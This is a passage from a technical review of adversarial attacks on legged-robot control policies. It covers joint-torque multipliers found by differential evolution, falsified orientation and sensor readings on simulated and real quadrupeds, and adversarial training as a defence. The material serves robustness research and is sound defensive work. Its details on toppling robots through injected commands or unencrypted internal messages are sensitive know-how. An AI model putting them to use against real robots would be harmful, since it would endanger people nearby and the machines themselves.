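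The method also mixes each new candidate with an existing one. Each joint takes the new value with a probability of about 0.7 and otherwise keeps the old value, but at least one joint always takes the new value. The mixture replaces the existing candidate if its average reward is no higher. Early in the search the candidates are far apart, so the differences between them are large and the search is broad. As the candidates gather around a strong attack, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer, without anyone having to set a step size.

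Otomo and colleagues used 120 candidates for the quadruped and simulated 100 walks for each, so one generation took 12,000 walks. For the humanoid, with 255 candidates, it took 25,500. This is feasible in simulation, but a real robot that needed 20 seconds per walk would take almost three days to complete 12,000 walks, even without pauses to pick it up after a fall. In practice, an attacker would search in simulation and hope that the result carried over to the real robot, which can only be confirmed by testing on hardware.

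Each method had 1,250 minutes (about 21 hours) for the quadruped and 2,250 minutes for the humanoid. On the quadruped, differential evolution found the strongest attack and converged fastest, but on the humanoid it did no better than random search.

### Why Ant fell and Humanoid did not

The quadruped was Ant-v2 and the humanoid was Humanoid-v2, both standard simulated robots in reinforcement learning research. Ant has eight driven joints, a hip and an ankle on each leg, and Humanoid has seventeen. The policy commands torques directly on both. Otomo and colleagues ran 1,000 walks at each attack strength ε from 0 to 0.5.

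Ant's reward fell sharply once ε reached 0.3. At 0.5, the best attack changed the commands to one leg's two joints by only −1 and +9 percent, and raised the commands to the other six joints by 33 to 49 percent. Most candidates in the last generation concentrated on the hip and ankle of the leg that contributes most to walking. The extra torque pushed the body upwards, and Ant tended to fall. Testing only for weak motors would have missed this attack, because it makes the joints too strong.

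Humanoid's rewards barely changed at any perturbation strength. Otomo and colleagues suggest that Humanoid may have learned how not to fall because it fell many times during training, or that joint errors may affect its walk less because it has fewer feet on the ground than Ant.

Later work from the same group casts doubt on both explanations. In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) attacked Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its policy had learned by practising in simulation, with the same algorithm as Ant and Humanoid. Hopper never has more than one foot on the ground and presumably fell often while learning, so on either explanation it should have coped well. With ε = 0.3, its average reward dropped from 2,529 to 346.

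Humanoid isn't robust in general either. Azakami, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial Body Shape Search for Legged Robots*, used differential evolution to change the length or thickness of a robot's body parts. Changes of up to 1 percent cut Humanoid's reward significantly, and changes of up to 10 percent eliminated nearly all of it. Ant withstood every change in thickness they tried, but changes in length of up to 5 percent reduced its reward by 60 percent. Humanoid may still have learned from its falls, but whatever it learned was narrow, since a policy could cope with torque errors and still be sensitive to its own proportions.

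The scoring probably explains part of the difference. Leaving out a small penalty for impacts, the reward at each step is

Ant: forward speed − 0.5 × ‖a‖² + 1

Humanoid: 3 × forward speed − 0.1 × ‖a‖² + 5

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared torque commands, counted after the attack has altered them. Suppose this sum is 1 and an attack raises every torque by 45 percent. The sum becomes 2.1. Ant then loses 0.55 points per step, more than half of its fixed bonus of 1, even if it walks exactly as before. Humanoid loses 0.11 points out of a bonus of 5. A search for the lowest reward on Ant will therefore favour errors that raise the torque, whether or not they bring the robot down. Otomo and colleagues did see Ant fall, so the danger isn't just an effect of the scoring. But they report rewards, not the share of walks that ended in a fall, and someone who has to stand next to the robot needs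 to know the second number.

Another possibility is that the search failed on Humanoid, though seventeen joints are not in themselves too many for differential evolution. Azakami and colleagues found damaging changes to Humanoid's body by searching over about as many parameters.

One trained policy also cannot represent every policy on the same body. Ayabe and colleagues attacked three policies, each trained with a different algorithm, for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with one front leg and one back leg. The policies lost 12, 48 and 63 percent of their reward. How a policy is trained can therefore greatly affect how much reward it loses under attack.

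### Policies trained from fixed records

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely from records of earlier walks. Each record contains the robot's situation, the command it received, the reward, and the situation that followed. Training from records avoids the expense and risk of letting a half-trained robot practise. But the records don't show what would have happened if the robot had received a different command, so the training algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded commands.

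Ayabe and colleagues suspected that this caution would leave such policies unable to cope with errors that the records don't contain. They compared three offline algorithms with three online ones, which learn by trial and error in simulation. The offline policies learned from "expert" records, collected by a well-trained policy. The researchers then either drew the multipliers at random or searched for them over 30 generations of differential evolution. They set ε to 0.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and to 0.5 for Ant. The table gives each policy's average reward over 1,000 walks, averaged again over the three algorithms in each group.

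| Robot | Training | No errors | Random errors | Worst errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Offline | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| Hopper | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
| HalfCheetah | Offline | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| HalfCheetah | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| Ant | Offline | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| Ant | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |

Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline policies are more vulnerable than online ones. On HalfCheetah, offline policies lose 94 percent and online policies lose 42 percent. The difference is also clear on Ant, but on Hopper both groups lose about 85 percent.

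A walk ends when the robot falls, so a fallen robot collects no further penalties. Ant's average score of −1,280 therefore suggests that many of these robots stayed up for quite some time while using a lot of torque to little effect. The attack ruined the walk, but it may not have been especially good at causing falls. Hopper is penalised very little for torque, so its drop in score is better evidence that the robot fell.

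Ayabe and colleagues found that policies were more robust when trained on "medium" records, collected by a less capable policy, than on expert records. The average reward under the worst errors rose from 595 to 3,281 on HalfCheetah and from −1,280 to 1,711 on Ant. They attribute this to variety, since a mediocre policy gets into more kinds of situation than an expert. They found that the medium records were more varied than the expert ones for HalfCheetah and Ant but not for Hopper, where the gain was also smaller. Slower running could be a simpler explanation for part of the gain on HalfCheetah. Without errors, the medium policies there earned only about half as much reward, so they presumably ran more slowly, and a slow gait may be harder to upset.

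The researchers then tried adding the errors to the training data as a defence. They applied multipliers of up to 0.3 to all the commands in the expert records and trained new policies on the result. Random multipliers helped a little in some cases and hurt in others. Worst-case multipliers greatly reduced the average reward even without an attack, from 2,533 to 454 on Hopper, from 10,814 to 857 on HalfCheetah and from 4,467 to 1,069 on Ant.

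This happened because Ayabe and colleagues changed the commands in the records but not the results that followed. Suppose a robot once sent a torque command of 0.5 and took a good step. With a multiplier of 1.3, the altered record pairs that same good step with a command of 0.65, so a policy trained on it will learn to send 0.65. If an attacker then applies the multiplier for real, the joint receives 0.845, which is 69 percent too much instead of 30 percent. To cancel the attack, the policy would have to send about 0.385, which it could not learn from these records. The experiment therefore shows that the policy has to experience the consequences of joint errors, for instance through further practice in simulation under attack, not that training against such errors is useless. Ayabe and colleagues suggest much the same.

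### Why random errors look harmless

In every row of the table, random errors reduce the robot's reward far less than the worst errors of the same maximum size. When its joints are off by up to 30 percent, an offline HalfCheetah policy keeps 72 percent of its reward under random errors but only 6 percent under the errors the search found. Testing only with random errors would therefore overstate the policy's robustness.

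One reason is that the most damaging attacks depend on a combination of errors that random sampling rarely produces. The best attack on Ant raised six of the eight commands by at least 33 percent. If every error is equally likely to be anywhere between −50 and +50 percent, each joint has a 17 percent chance of an error that high. The chance that those six joints all have one is 0.17⁶, or about 1 in 41,000. Other combinations may be nearly as harmful, so this exaggerates how rare a dangerous draw is. But the chance of drawing one falls quickly as the number of joints grows, and real quadrupeds have twelve.

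Averages can also hide the worst results. One offline Hopper policy averaged 2,027 points under random errors, with a standard deviation of 1,394, compared with 93 without errors. Some of the random errors must therefore have been close to harmless and others close to disastrous. Anyone who has to use random errors should at least report the worst walks alongside the mean.

The largest gap between random and learned disturbances comes from a simulated Unitree G1. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a second neural network to make the robot fall, then compared it with random disturbances of the same kinds and within the same limits. A policy trained with domain randomization succeeded in 94.4 percent of its attempts under random disturbances and in none under the learned attack. This attack was much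 more powerful than a set of fixed multipliers, as it had access to all the information in the simulator and could falsify the sensor readings, alter the joint commands, change the stiffness and damping of the PD controller and scale the torques. It did all four at once, so the result doesn't show how much the joints alone contributed. The result still makes it hard to argue from Humanoid-v2 that two-legged robots are naturally difficult to topple.

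### Attacks that change from moment to moment

An intruder can also vary the errors over time. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) describes two attacks that add a new error to the commands at every step, with a limit on the total error. The simpler attack picks the most harmful error for the present step without considering later ones. The look-ahead attack simulates the next five or ten steps and decides how to divide the total error among those steps and among the joints.

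These attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker needs the policy's network as well as its training environment. The attacker uses the network to find harmful commands. A trained policy gives a low probability to commands it learned to avoid, so the attack pushes the robot's commands toward lower probability.

Lee and colleagues tested the attacks in simulation on a lunar lander and four walking or running bodies, with ten runs per setting. For the same total error, the look-ahead attack generally did more damage than the simpler one. With a small total on the lander, only the look-ahead attack had any effect. Its advantage shrank as the total grew, because the simpler attack then did serious harm too. On a two-legged walker, the left hip received more of the error than any other joint in most runs, so the attack can also identify the joint that most needs protection.

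A few strong bursts of error tended to do less harm than many weaker errors, since the robot could recover between bursts. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) make a related argument in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*. Like others, they limit the size of the error at each step to ε, but they also limit how much it can change from one step to the next, typically to a fifth of ε. At 50 steps a second, such an attack needs a fifth of a second to go from a full push one way to a full push the other way. They point out that a steady push in one direction can be harder to balance against than pushes that alternate between left and right, and that the limit on change makes the search easier by leaving fewer options to consider. A heavy leg also has too much inertia to move much if the torque error reverses every 20 milliseconds.

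An attacker can also choose when to interfere. Zhang and colleagues penalized their attacking network for every step at which it interfered, so it learned to interfere sparingly. In one of their examples, it does nothing while the G1 walks on flat ground, then disturbs a few steps as the robot starts to climb a staircase, and the robot falls. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used false sensor readings to bring down two simulated quadrupeds, and the falsifications rose and fell at regular intervals, possibly in time with the robots' steps. The effect of joint errors should depend on timing at least as much because, as Sabouri notes, the robot has less margin for error while some of its feet are in the air.

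Timed attacks are harder to carry out than attacks with fixed multipliers. The look-ahead attack replays every earlier command in an exact copy of the simulation before it plans its next move, which is impossible with a real robot. An intruder on a real robot would need live measurements of its movements and a model that could predict the next few steps fast enough. On a G1, the intruder might get the measurements from the unencrypted internal messages. Once the fixed multipliers have been found, an attacker can apply them without live measurements or a predictive model.

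Other attacks disable joints altogether. Otomo and colleagues cite 2021 work in which Fan Yang and others used a greedy search to look for the most harmful joint stoppages while training a policy to cope with them. A greedy search usually picks the worst single joint, then the worst one to add to it. It is quick but can miss two joints whose failures are harmless separately but disastrous together. For complete failures, engineers may not need a shortcut. A robot with twelve joints has only 298 combinations of one, two or three disabled joints, and testing each with 100 simulated walks takes 29,800 walks, as many as the search on Ant used in two and a half generations.

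### What a fixed multiplier leaves out

A fixed multiplier is easy to search for and reproduce, but it covers only a small part of what can go wrong in an actuator. Setting δ = −1 represents a limp joint, but a bound of 0.5 on |δ| excludes that value. No value of δ represents a locked joint, which applies whatever torque is needed to resist movement.

A multiplier also has no effect when the command is zero, which is when some real errors, such as those caused by delay, are largest. Ayabe and colleagues mention actuator lag, the time between a command and the torque it produces, as a common problem on real robots. If a joint command swings smoothly back and forth twice a second and arrives 20 milliseconds late, the joint is still receiving about a quarter of the peak value when the command crosses zero, an error that no fixed multiplier of the command can produce. An offset, such as the false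 encoder calibration that somebody might plant in a repair shop, also remains when the command is zero.

A weak or hot motor often saturates, which means it produces small torques normally and falls short only when the robot needs a large one. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) models this on the Unitree Go1 by lowering each joint's maximum torque and leaving torques below the new maximum unchanged. If damage halves a joint's maximum from 30 newton-metres to 15, a robot that needs 10 for ordinary walking still walks normally, but when it stumbles and needs 25 to catch itself, it gets only 15. A multiplier of 0.5 would weaken the joint from the first step, whereas the lower maximum has no effect until the robot needs more than 15 newton-metres. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) similarly limits commands,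 cutting a simulated quadruped's command range to as little as 30 percent of normal.

Real errors can also depend on what the robot is doing, since friction and gearbox play vary with a joint's position and speed. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) imitates this in training with a function that uses the simulation's state to compute a different torque error at every step. It chooses these functions at random, so this is not an attack, but an attacker could search for the most damaging one. That search would be much harder, because it would have to find a whole function instead of one number per joint.

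Finally, the formula has different effects on different robots. In the simulations of Otomo and colleagues, the command is a torque, so a 10 percent error changes the torque by 10 percent. Most real legged robots instead receive target angles, whose size depends on where the manufacturer put the zero. If a knee's target is −1.5 radians and a hip's is 0, a 10 percent error moves the knee's target by 0.15 radian and leaves the hip's unchanged. At a stiffness of 40 newton-metres per radian, that changes the knee's torque by 6 newton-metres. If the attack instead multiplies the policy's raw output, which on the Go1 is the distance from the normal standing angle, it may not affect the knee of a robot that is standing still either. A bound of 0.1 can therefore allow a severe attack in one study and a trivial one in another, so a fair comparison has to convert the errors into newton-metres at each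 joint.

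## What attacks have done to the controllers of real robots

The searches for damaging joint errors described so far all ran in simulation. The clearest evidence from real hardware comes from Shi and colleagues, who destabilised an ANYmal, a quadruped developed in Switzerland, by falsifying its estimate of its own orientation and the speed commands it received from the operator. They did not tamper with the actuators, so the joints received the targets that the policy had computed. The experiment shows how little it can take to upset a good walking policy, but it tested only false inputs and provides no direct evidence about joint errors.

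### The attack on ANYmal

The policy was a difficult target because it seldom failed in the field. Its developers had trained it for places like caves and snowy mountains, and it helped the team CERBERUS win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an American competition for robots that explore underground.

Shi and colleagues trained a second neural network to make this policy fail. The attacking network received the same inputs as the policy and produced new disturbances 50 times a second. It could command any speed up to 0.5 metres per second forwards, backwards or sideways, and any turning rate up to 0.5 radian per second. It could shift the estimates of roll, pitch and yaw by up to 3 degrees each. In simulation it could also push on the feet with up to 15 newtons, about the weight of 1.5 kg. Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per step, so an orientation error took at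 least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3 degrees.

When the researchers trained an attacker by rewarding it for lowering the policy's own reward, it learned to make the robot walk badly rather than fall. As in the Ant simulations, a fallen robot loses no further points, so the attacker did best by keeping the robot on its feet.

Their own formula penalises the attacker for every step on which the robot stays up. With the weights they used to produce falls, the attacker's reward at each step is

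−1 + 0.1 × g + 0.05 × (ωx² + ωy²) + 5 × Σ max(0, |τᵢ| / τᵢ,max − 1)

Here g is −1 when the robot is upright and rises as it tips over, while ωx and ωy are the speeds at which the body rolls and pitches. The last term adds up how far each joint's torque τᵢ exceeds a soft limit. Rolling at 2 radians per second adds 0.2, and a single motor 20 percent over its limit adds 1. These terms speed up learning because they reward the attacker for nearly making the robot fall. Without the terms for tilt and for roll and pitch speed, training took 650 iterations instead of 240, and without the torque term it took 720. Without the constant −1, the attacker never learned to make the robot fall.

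With other weights, the simulated attacks caused other failures. In one, the robot's body hit a front leg. In another, a knee motor exceeded its torque limit, so false inputs may be able to overload a motor even if nobody alters its command.

An attacker trained on this reward alone tends to jump between its extreme values from one step to the next. Errors on a real robot rarely do this, so the researchers also penalised the product of the sizes of the weights in the attacker network's layers. This product limits how sharply the network's output can change when its input changes, so a lower value gives a smoother attack. A smoother attack is more like an accident, but an intruder could still use abrupt changes.

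### Three degrees but not two

The researchers couldn't accurately reproduce the pushes on the feet in the real world, so they attacked the real robot with only false orientations and false commands, on flat ground. In both simulation and reality, the robot kept walking with orientation errors of up to 2 degrees but lost its balance with errors of up to 3 degrees. The researchers stopped the real robot just before it hit the floor to avoid damaging it.

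Shi and colleagues don't report how often they repeated the test, so the threshold is approximate. The agreement with the simulation still gives some support to the simulated searches described earlier, although joint errors may carry over less well from simulation to a real robot, because their effects depend on friction, delays and torque limits.

Even on a flat indoor floor, the robot's own orientation estimate was at times off by almost 3 degrees, and such errors grow on slippery or uneven ground. The researchers conclude that the risk of such a failure in normal operation is "non-negligible". But the policy's good record in the field suggests that the risk is small, because ordinary errors would have to occur in a harmful order and coincide with unlucky commands. An intruder can arrange this deliberately, but needs live measurements from the robot and the ability to overwrite its orientation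 estimate. Someone with that much access could probably alter the joint targets as well. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the policy's safety margin is narrow than that intruders pose a new danger.

In simulation, no single kind of disturbance within these limits could make the robot fall, but any two kinds together could. This is mildly reassuring about flaws that give an intruder only the operator's controls, although a real intruder might command higher speeds or steer the robot towards a staircase. In one simulated attack, the attacking network turned the robot towards the edge of the stairs before toppling it. Because two kinds of disturbance together can succeed where one fails, a policy might pass a test that alters only the joint commands and still fall if its tilt estimate were slightly wrong at the same time.

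The same method also worked against a controller that plans the robot's movements with an explicit model of the robot instead of a neural network. With the same limits on commands and orientation errors, the attack made a simulated Unitree A1 quadruped fall.

### A hundred volunteers

Engineers often look for weaknesses by hand, pushing the robot or feeding it noisy readings. To find out how well people do this, Shi and colleagues asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple a simulated robot. The robot used a simpler policy that couldn't sense the terrain and hadn't been trained against random pushes. The volunteers could push its body with up to 100 newtons in each horizontal direction and override its sideways and turning commands. Each had five minutes after learning the controls, and only three succeeded.

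The researchers then trained an attacking network under similar restrictions. It received no joint measurements and could change its output only five times a second. It brought the robot down in an average of 1.38 seconds, while the three successful volunteers averaged 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. The falls were also more violent, with the robot rolling at 5.0 radians per second as it fell, compared with 1.5 to 2.8 in the volunteers' attacks.

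The volunteers had only five minutes each, while the network had been through a long training run. The trial is therefore good evidence that an engineer with a joystick can miss serious weaknesses, as random pushes did. It gives little reason to think attackers would struggle, since they could train a network of their own.

### Later attacks on simulated sensor readings

Two attacks published in March 2025 falsify the sensor readings of simulated quadrupeds. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes one, STAR, and its tests on an ANYmal and Unitree's Aliengo. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related attack, AGMR, and its tests on an ANYmal on three kinds of ground.

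STAR and AGMR are both white-box attacks. They use the policy's network to calculate whether a small increase or a small decrease in each sensor reading would change the policy's output more. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses which readings get the largest errors. On the quadrupeds, STAR concentrated on the body's orientation and on the angles and speeds of the front legs' joints. AGMR also adjusts during training how strongly it concentrates on the chosen readings.

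Each run lasted up to four seconds and ended early if any part of the robot other than a foot touched the ground. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result without the attack, then with it.

| Attack | Robot and ground | Average reward per step | Speed (m/s) | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | Aliengo | 0.94, 0.62 | 3.8, 3.3 | 0.46%, 1.42% of control steps |
| STAR | ANYmal | 1.14, 0.71 | 4.0, 3.1 | 0.03%, 0.75% of control steps |
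| AGMR | ANYmal, flat | 0.98, 0.62 | 3.7, 2.2 | 0, 4 in 10 runs |
| AGMR | ANYmal, hills | 0.92, 0.70 | 3.7, 2.4 | 0, 3 in 10 runs |
| AGMR | ANYmal, obstacles | 0.88, 0.49 | 3.6, 2.3 | 0, 3 in 10 runs |

The fall rates for STAR look small because they count falls per control step, at 100 steps per second. A rate of 0.75 percent means one fall for every 1.3 seconds of running, compared with one every 40 seconds for the ANYmal without an attack. The Aliengo's rate without an attack corresponds to a fall every 2.2 seconds. If that rate is accurate, the Aliengo fell in most of its four-second runs before any attack, so the ANYmal results are the better evidence.

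AGMR caused ten falls in 30 runs, whereas random errors of the same maximum size caused one. Two older methods, which also use the policy's network but don't learn where to concentrate the errors, caused eight falls each. With so few runs, the difference between eight and ten is too small to show that AGMR works better.

Both attacks were trained only to lower the policy's reward, an objective that had failed to topple the robot for Shi and colleagues. It probably worked here because these policies receive a positive reward for running fast, so a fall takes away all the reward they would have received in the rest of the run.

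These policies were also easier targets than the one from the DARPA competition. Their reward covered only speed and torque, and they ran at almost 4 metres per second, which left little time to recover. The errors may also have been larger. If the limits apply to angles in radians, they allow orientation errors of up to 1.4 degrees for STAR on the Aliengo, 5.7 degrees for STAR on the ANYmal and 7.2 degrees for AGMR. Neither attack has a reported hardware test, so the two-year-old ANYmal experiment remains the stronger evidence about real robots.

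### Are joint-torque attacks realistic?

Two of Shi and colleagues' objections to the joint attack on Ant are correct: the model is simplified, and nobody had tested the attack on a real robot. Both facts limit what anyone can infer from Ant about a particular product.

Their third objection, that extreme torque failures are rare, needs more care. Otomo and colleagues present their attack as a way to diagnose instability before it causes harm, and not all the errors they allowed were extreme. Errors of up to 30 percent were enough to cut Ant's reward sharply. However, the strongest attack needed six joints to be too strong at once, which independent faults would rarely produce. A shared cause is more plausible. If the simulator underestimated how much torque a type of motor delivers for a given command, every joint with that motor would be too strong. The Ant result is therefore a more convincing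 warning about modelling errors than about broken motors, though 30 percent would be a large mistake for an engineer who had measured the motors.

The attack on ANYmal also depends on an unlikely combination of individually ordinary errors, but the researchers could compare their 3-degree limit with errors measured on the robot. Research on joint attacks could answer much of the objection similarly by measuring how far the torque of worn and hot actuators departs from the commanded torque and setting the perturbation bound accordingly.

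### What a PD controller does with a weakened motor

A torque error affects a robot with a PD controller differently than it affects Ant, because the controller responds to the joint's actual position.

Suppose a knee has to support a load of 20 newton-metres, and the stiffness kp is 100 newton-metres per radian, as on the simulated robots that STAR attacked. The joint comes to rest where the spring term balances the load:

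100 × error = 20, so error = 0.2 radian

If an attack or a fault cuts the motor's torque by 30 percent, the balance becomes

0.7 × 100 × error = 20, so error ≈ 0.29 radian

The knee bends by another 0.09 radian (about 5 degrees) and then carries the full 20 newton-metres again. If the thigh and shin are each 30 cm long and the knee was already bent by 1.5 radians, the hip moves about 2 cm closer to the foot. The policy can correct this by moving the joint's target 0.09 radian further. On a robot with direct torque control, the torque would stay at 14 newton-metres and the knee would keep bending until the policy commanded more torque.

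Extra torque moves a joint less than missing torque does. If the motor is 30 percent too strong, the knee's angle error shrinks from 0.2 to 0.15 radian, a movement of only 0.05 radian. An attack like the one on Ant, which mainly made joints too strong, might therefore have little effect on a PD-controlled robot that is standing or walking slowly.

The PD controller can't compensate once the motor reaches its limit. If the knee motor can normally produce 25 newton-metres, a 30 percent cut leaves 17.5. That is less than the load, so the leg folds no matter how large the error becomes.

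Compensation also takes time, because the joint has to move before the PD controller can respond. In the earlier example of a trotting 50 kg quadruped, with 25 kg on each supporting leg, the knee would take roughly 0.08 seconds to reach the new resting angle. If each foot is on the ground for only 0.15 seconds, half the step is over by then. The knee would also overshoot, since the damping on the simulated robots is low (kd = 1). An attacker might be able to make this bouncing grow by reversing the error in time with it.

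The PD controller offers no protection if the attacker changes the target angle, because it drives the joint towards whatever target it receives. Shifting the target by 0.09 radian makes the resting knee bend as far as cutting its torque by 30 percent does, and only the policy can correct the shift.

A constant torque error of 30 percent is therefore probably less dangerous to a slow PD-controlled robot than the results on Ant suggest. The results are much weaker evidence about a robot that is running, is close to its torque limits, or has targets an attacker can alter.

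### No known joint attack on a real legged robot

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of a deliberate joint attack on a real legged robot, though there may be one in little-noticed work. In the closest experiment on a PD-controlled robot, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind AGMR) attacked a simulated G1 with a combination of joint errors and false sensor readings. On the real G1, they tested only how well policies crossed rough terrain and performed a dance, without any attack.

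Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, also attacked a simulated G1. They assumed the attacker already had access to the robot's internal messaging system, and had AI coding agents write programs that sent false messages over it. The robot had to walk 3 metres across flat ground. It succeeded in all eight runs without an attack, but 30 of 40 attacks on the undefended robot stopped it from finishing. Some attacks led it off its route, and others made it fall.

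In one of the falls, the attacking program sent actuator commands that competed with the genuine ones. This supports the earlier concern that an intruder may be able to topple a robot by adding false joint commands without blocking the real ones. False sensor readings combined with injected motor commands caused another fall. The researchers didn't look for the smallest joint error that could cause a fall.

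Other work is related but doesn't fill the gap. *Not an Accident* (2026) reproduced an attack on a real humanoid, but the attack inserted a false movement goal that drove the robot's arm into an obstacle. Sabouri cites a 2020 method for disrupting the control of a robot's joint speeds with injected signals, and reasonably infers, without measuring it, that the consequences would be worse for quadrupeds because their stability depends so closely on timing.

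A first hardware test would need little special equipment. A few lines of software could carry out the attack by altering the joint targets by a set amount. A slack rope from an overhead frame could catch the robot, and an automatic stop could end each trial before the robot hit the floor, much as in the ANYmal experiment.

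## Training a policy to withstand joint perturbations

Once a search has found joint errors that make a simulated robot fall, engineers can put those errors into the simulator and carry on training. This is adversarial training. Its ideal goal is the policy that does best under the worst errors allowed:

max over π of { min over δ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] }, where −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε

Here π is the policy, δ is the set of joint errors and r is the reward at each step. The inner minimum is the search for the most damaging errors, and the outer maximum is ordinary reinforcement learning. A policy that did well on this max-min objective would be guaranteed an average reward of at least the inner minimum under any errors within the bound.

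Nobody can compute the worst joint perturbations exactly throughout training. Every change to the policy can change which perturbations hurt it most, so the search for them has to start again. Otomo and colleagues gave each search on the simulated quadruped Ant 1,250 minutes. One of Ant's walks lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a training run of 1 million steps contains at least 1,000 walks, and 1,000 searches would take about 2.4 years. A search might also miss the worst perturbations, making the policy look safer than it is. Every practical method therefore takes a shortcut in the search, and the choice of shortcut largely determines what the trained policy can withstand.

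### An opponent that learns too

In 2017 Lerrel Pinto and others proposed robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns its task while a second network, the adversary, learns to apply forces that disturb the robot. Each is held fixed while the other trains. This takes much less compute than searching for disturbances from scratch each round, because the adversary keeps what it learned in the last round and only has to adjust to the latest changes in the policy. But the policy trains only against the disturbances that the adversary finds.

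Chen Tessler, Yonathan Efroni and Shie Mannor moved the opponent into the robot's commands in 2019. In one version, the opponent's command replaces the policy's with a small probability α. In the other, the joint receives a mixture of the policy's command a and the opponent's command b:

a′ = (1 − α) × a + α × b

With α = 0.1, the opponent contributes a tenth of every command. It can do harm even when the policy's command is zero, whereas multiplying a zero command leaves it unchanged.

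In the work on joint stoppages mentioned earlier, Fan Yang and others apply the same idea to accidental faults, using a greedy search instead of an opponent network.

### Fine-tuning under precomputed errors

A shortcut that takes less computation is to do the whole inner search in advance. *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) tested this on three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. The same group had earlier found that policies trained from fixed records were especially fragile on these robots. Its first attempt at a defence failed because it altered the recorded commands but not the results that followed. The new method trains the policy further in simulation, where altered commands change what happens next.

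Training begins with 5 million steps on clean expert records. During this stage the policy maximises

(estimated future reward) − ‖π(s) − a‖²

where π(s) is the command it would send in situation s and a is the command in the records. The second term keeps the policy close to the records, which discourages the unusual commands that could compensate for a faulty joint. The researchers then run differential evolution against the finished policy and save the damaging multipliers it finds. In the last stage, the policy practises for another 1 million steps without the second term, and with probability q the simulator applies a saved set of multipliers to its commands.

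The training algorithm stores the command the policy chose, together with the reward and movement that the altered command produced. The policy can therefore learn to send 0.385 in the earlier example, where a joint needs a torque command of 0.5 and the attack multiplies commands by 1.3.

It is unclear how the errors were spread over time during training. Ayabe and colleagues define q in their text as the probability of disturbing a whole walk, but their pseudocode draws again at every step. They set q to 0.5 for Hopper and 0.1 for the other two robots. With q = 0.1, the policy faced errors either throughout about one walk in ten or at about one step in ten of every walk. The tests apply errors at every step, so in the second case the policy never trained under test conditions.

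The table gives the results on a scale where 0 matches random commands and 100 matches an expert policy. The errors are at most 30 percent for Hopper and HalfCheetah and at most 50 percent for Ant.

| Robot | Errors in the test | Records only | From scratch under attack | Fine-tuned, no errors | Fine-tuned, random errors | Fine-tuned under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | None | 111.1 | 80.9 | 88.5 | 102.5 | 84.3 |
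| Hopper | Random | 62.9 | 77.2 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 89.3 |
| Hopper | Attack | 13.7 | 57.0 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | None | 96.6 | 34.2 | 92.7 | 93.7 | 89.7 |
| HalfCheetah | Random | 75.0 | 30.5 | 73.4 | 82.7 | 73.8 |
| HalfCheetah | Attack | 12.1 | 27.6 | 41.0 | 51.7 | 55.3 |
| Ant | None | 119.9 | 34.4 | 127.7 | 134.2 | 130.0 |
| Ant | Random | 86.6 | 31.8 | 103.4 | 104.6 | 99.6 |
| Ant | Attack | −21.0 | 24.0 | 32.9 | 56.2 | 91.6 |

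On Ant, the policy trained only on recorded data scores −21.0 under attack. Fine-tuning under attack raises this to 91.6, which is 30 percent below the fine-tuned policy's score of 130.0 without errors. The attack lowers the fine-tuned policy's score by 38 percent on HalfCheetah and by almost nothing on Hopper.

On Ant, the policy trained from scratch under attack scored only 24.0 with the attack and 34.4 without it, so it had barely learned to walk. It kept 70 percent of its normal score under attack, the same share as the fine-tuned policy. The main benefit of starting from recorded data is therefore that the robot learns to walk well.

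Much of the improvement came from training without deliberate attacks. On HalfCheetah, training in simulation with no errors raised the score under attack from 12.1 to 41.0, and training with random errors raised it to 51.7. Using errors found by search instead of random ones added less than 4 points on HalfCheetah but 35 on Ant, so whether the search is worthwhile depends a lot on the robot.

### How often to attack

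A constant q may be too harsh at the start of fine-tuning and too mild at the end. Ayabe and colleagues therefore tried two schedules. The linear one raises q by a fixed amount at each update. The adaptive one raises q when the policy improves and lowers it when the policy gets worse:

change in q = η × (R̄ₙ − R̄ₙ₋₁), with R̄ₙ = βRₙ + (1 − β)R̄ₙ₋₁

Rₙ is the score in the latest evaluation, and R̄ₙ is a smoothed version of it. The researchers used β = 0.9, which smooths very little. If scores are fractions of the expert's, a policy with a smoothed score of 0.60 that now scores 0.70 gets a new smoothed score of 0.69. With Ant's η of 0.3, q rises by 0.027.

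Added up over many updates, the intermediate scores cancel. As long as q stays between 0 and 1,

q = q at the start + η × (R̄ now − R̄ at the start)

The adaptive schedule ties the amount of attack to how much the policy has improved. The evaluations also include attacks at the current q, so if q rises too fast, the score drops and q comes down again.

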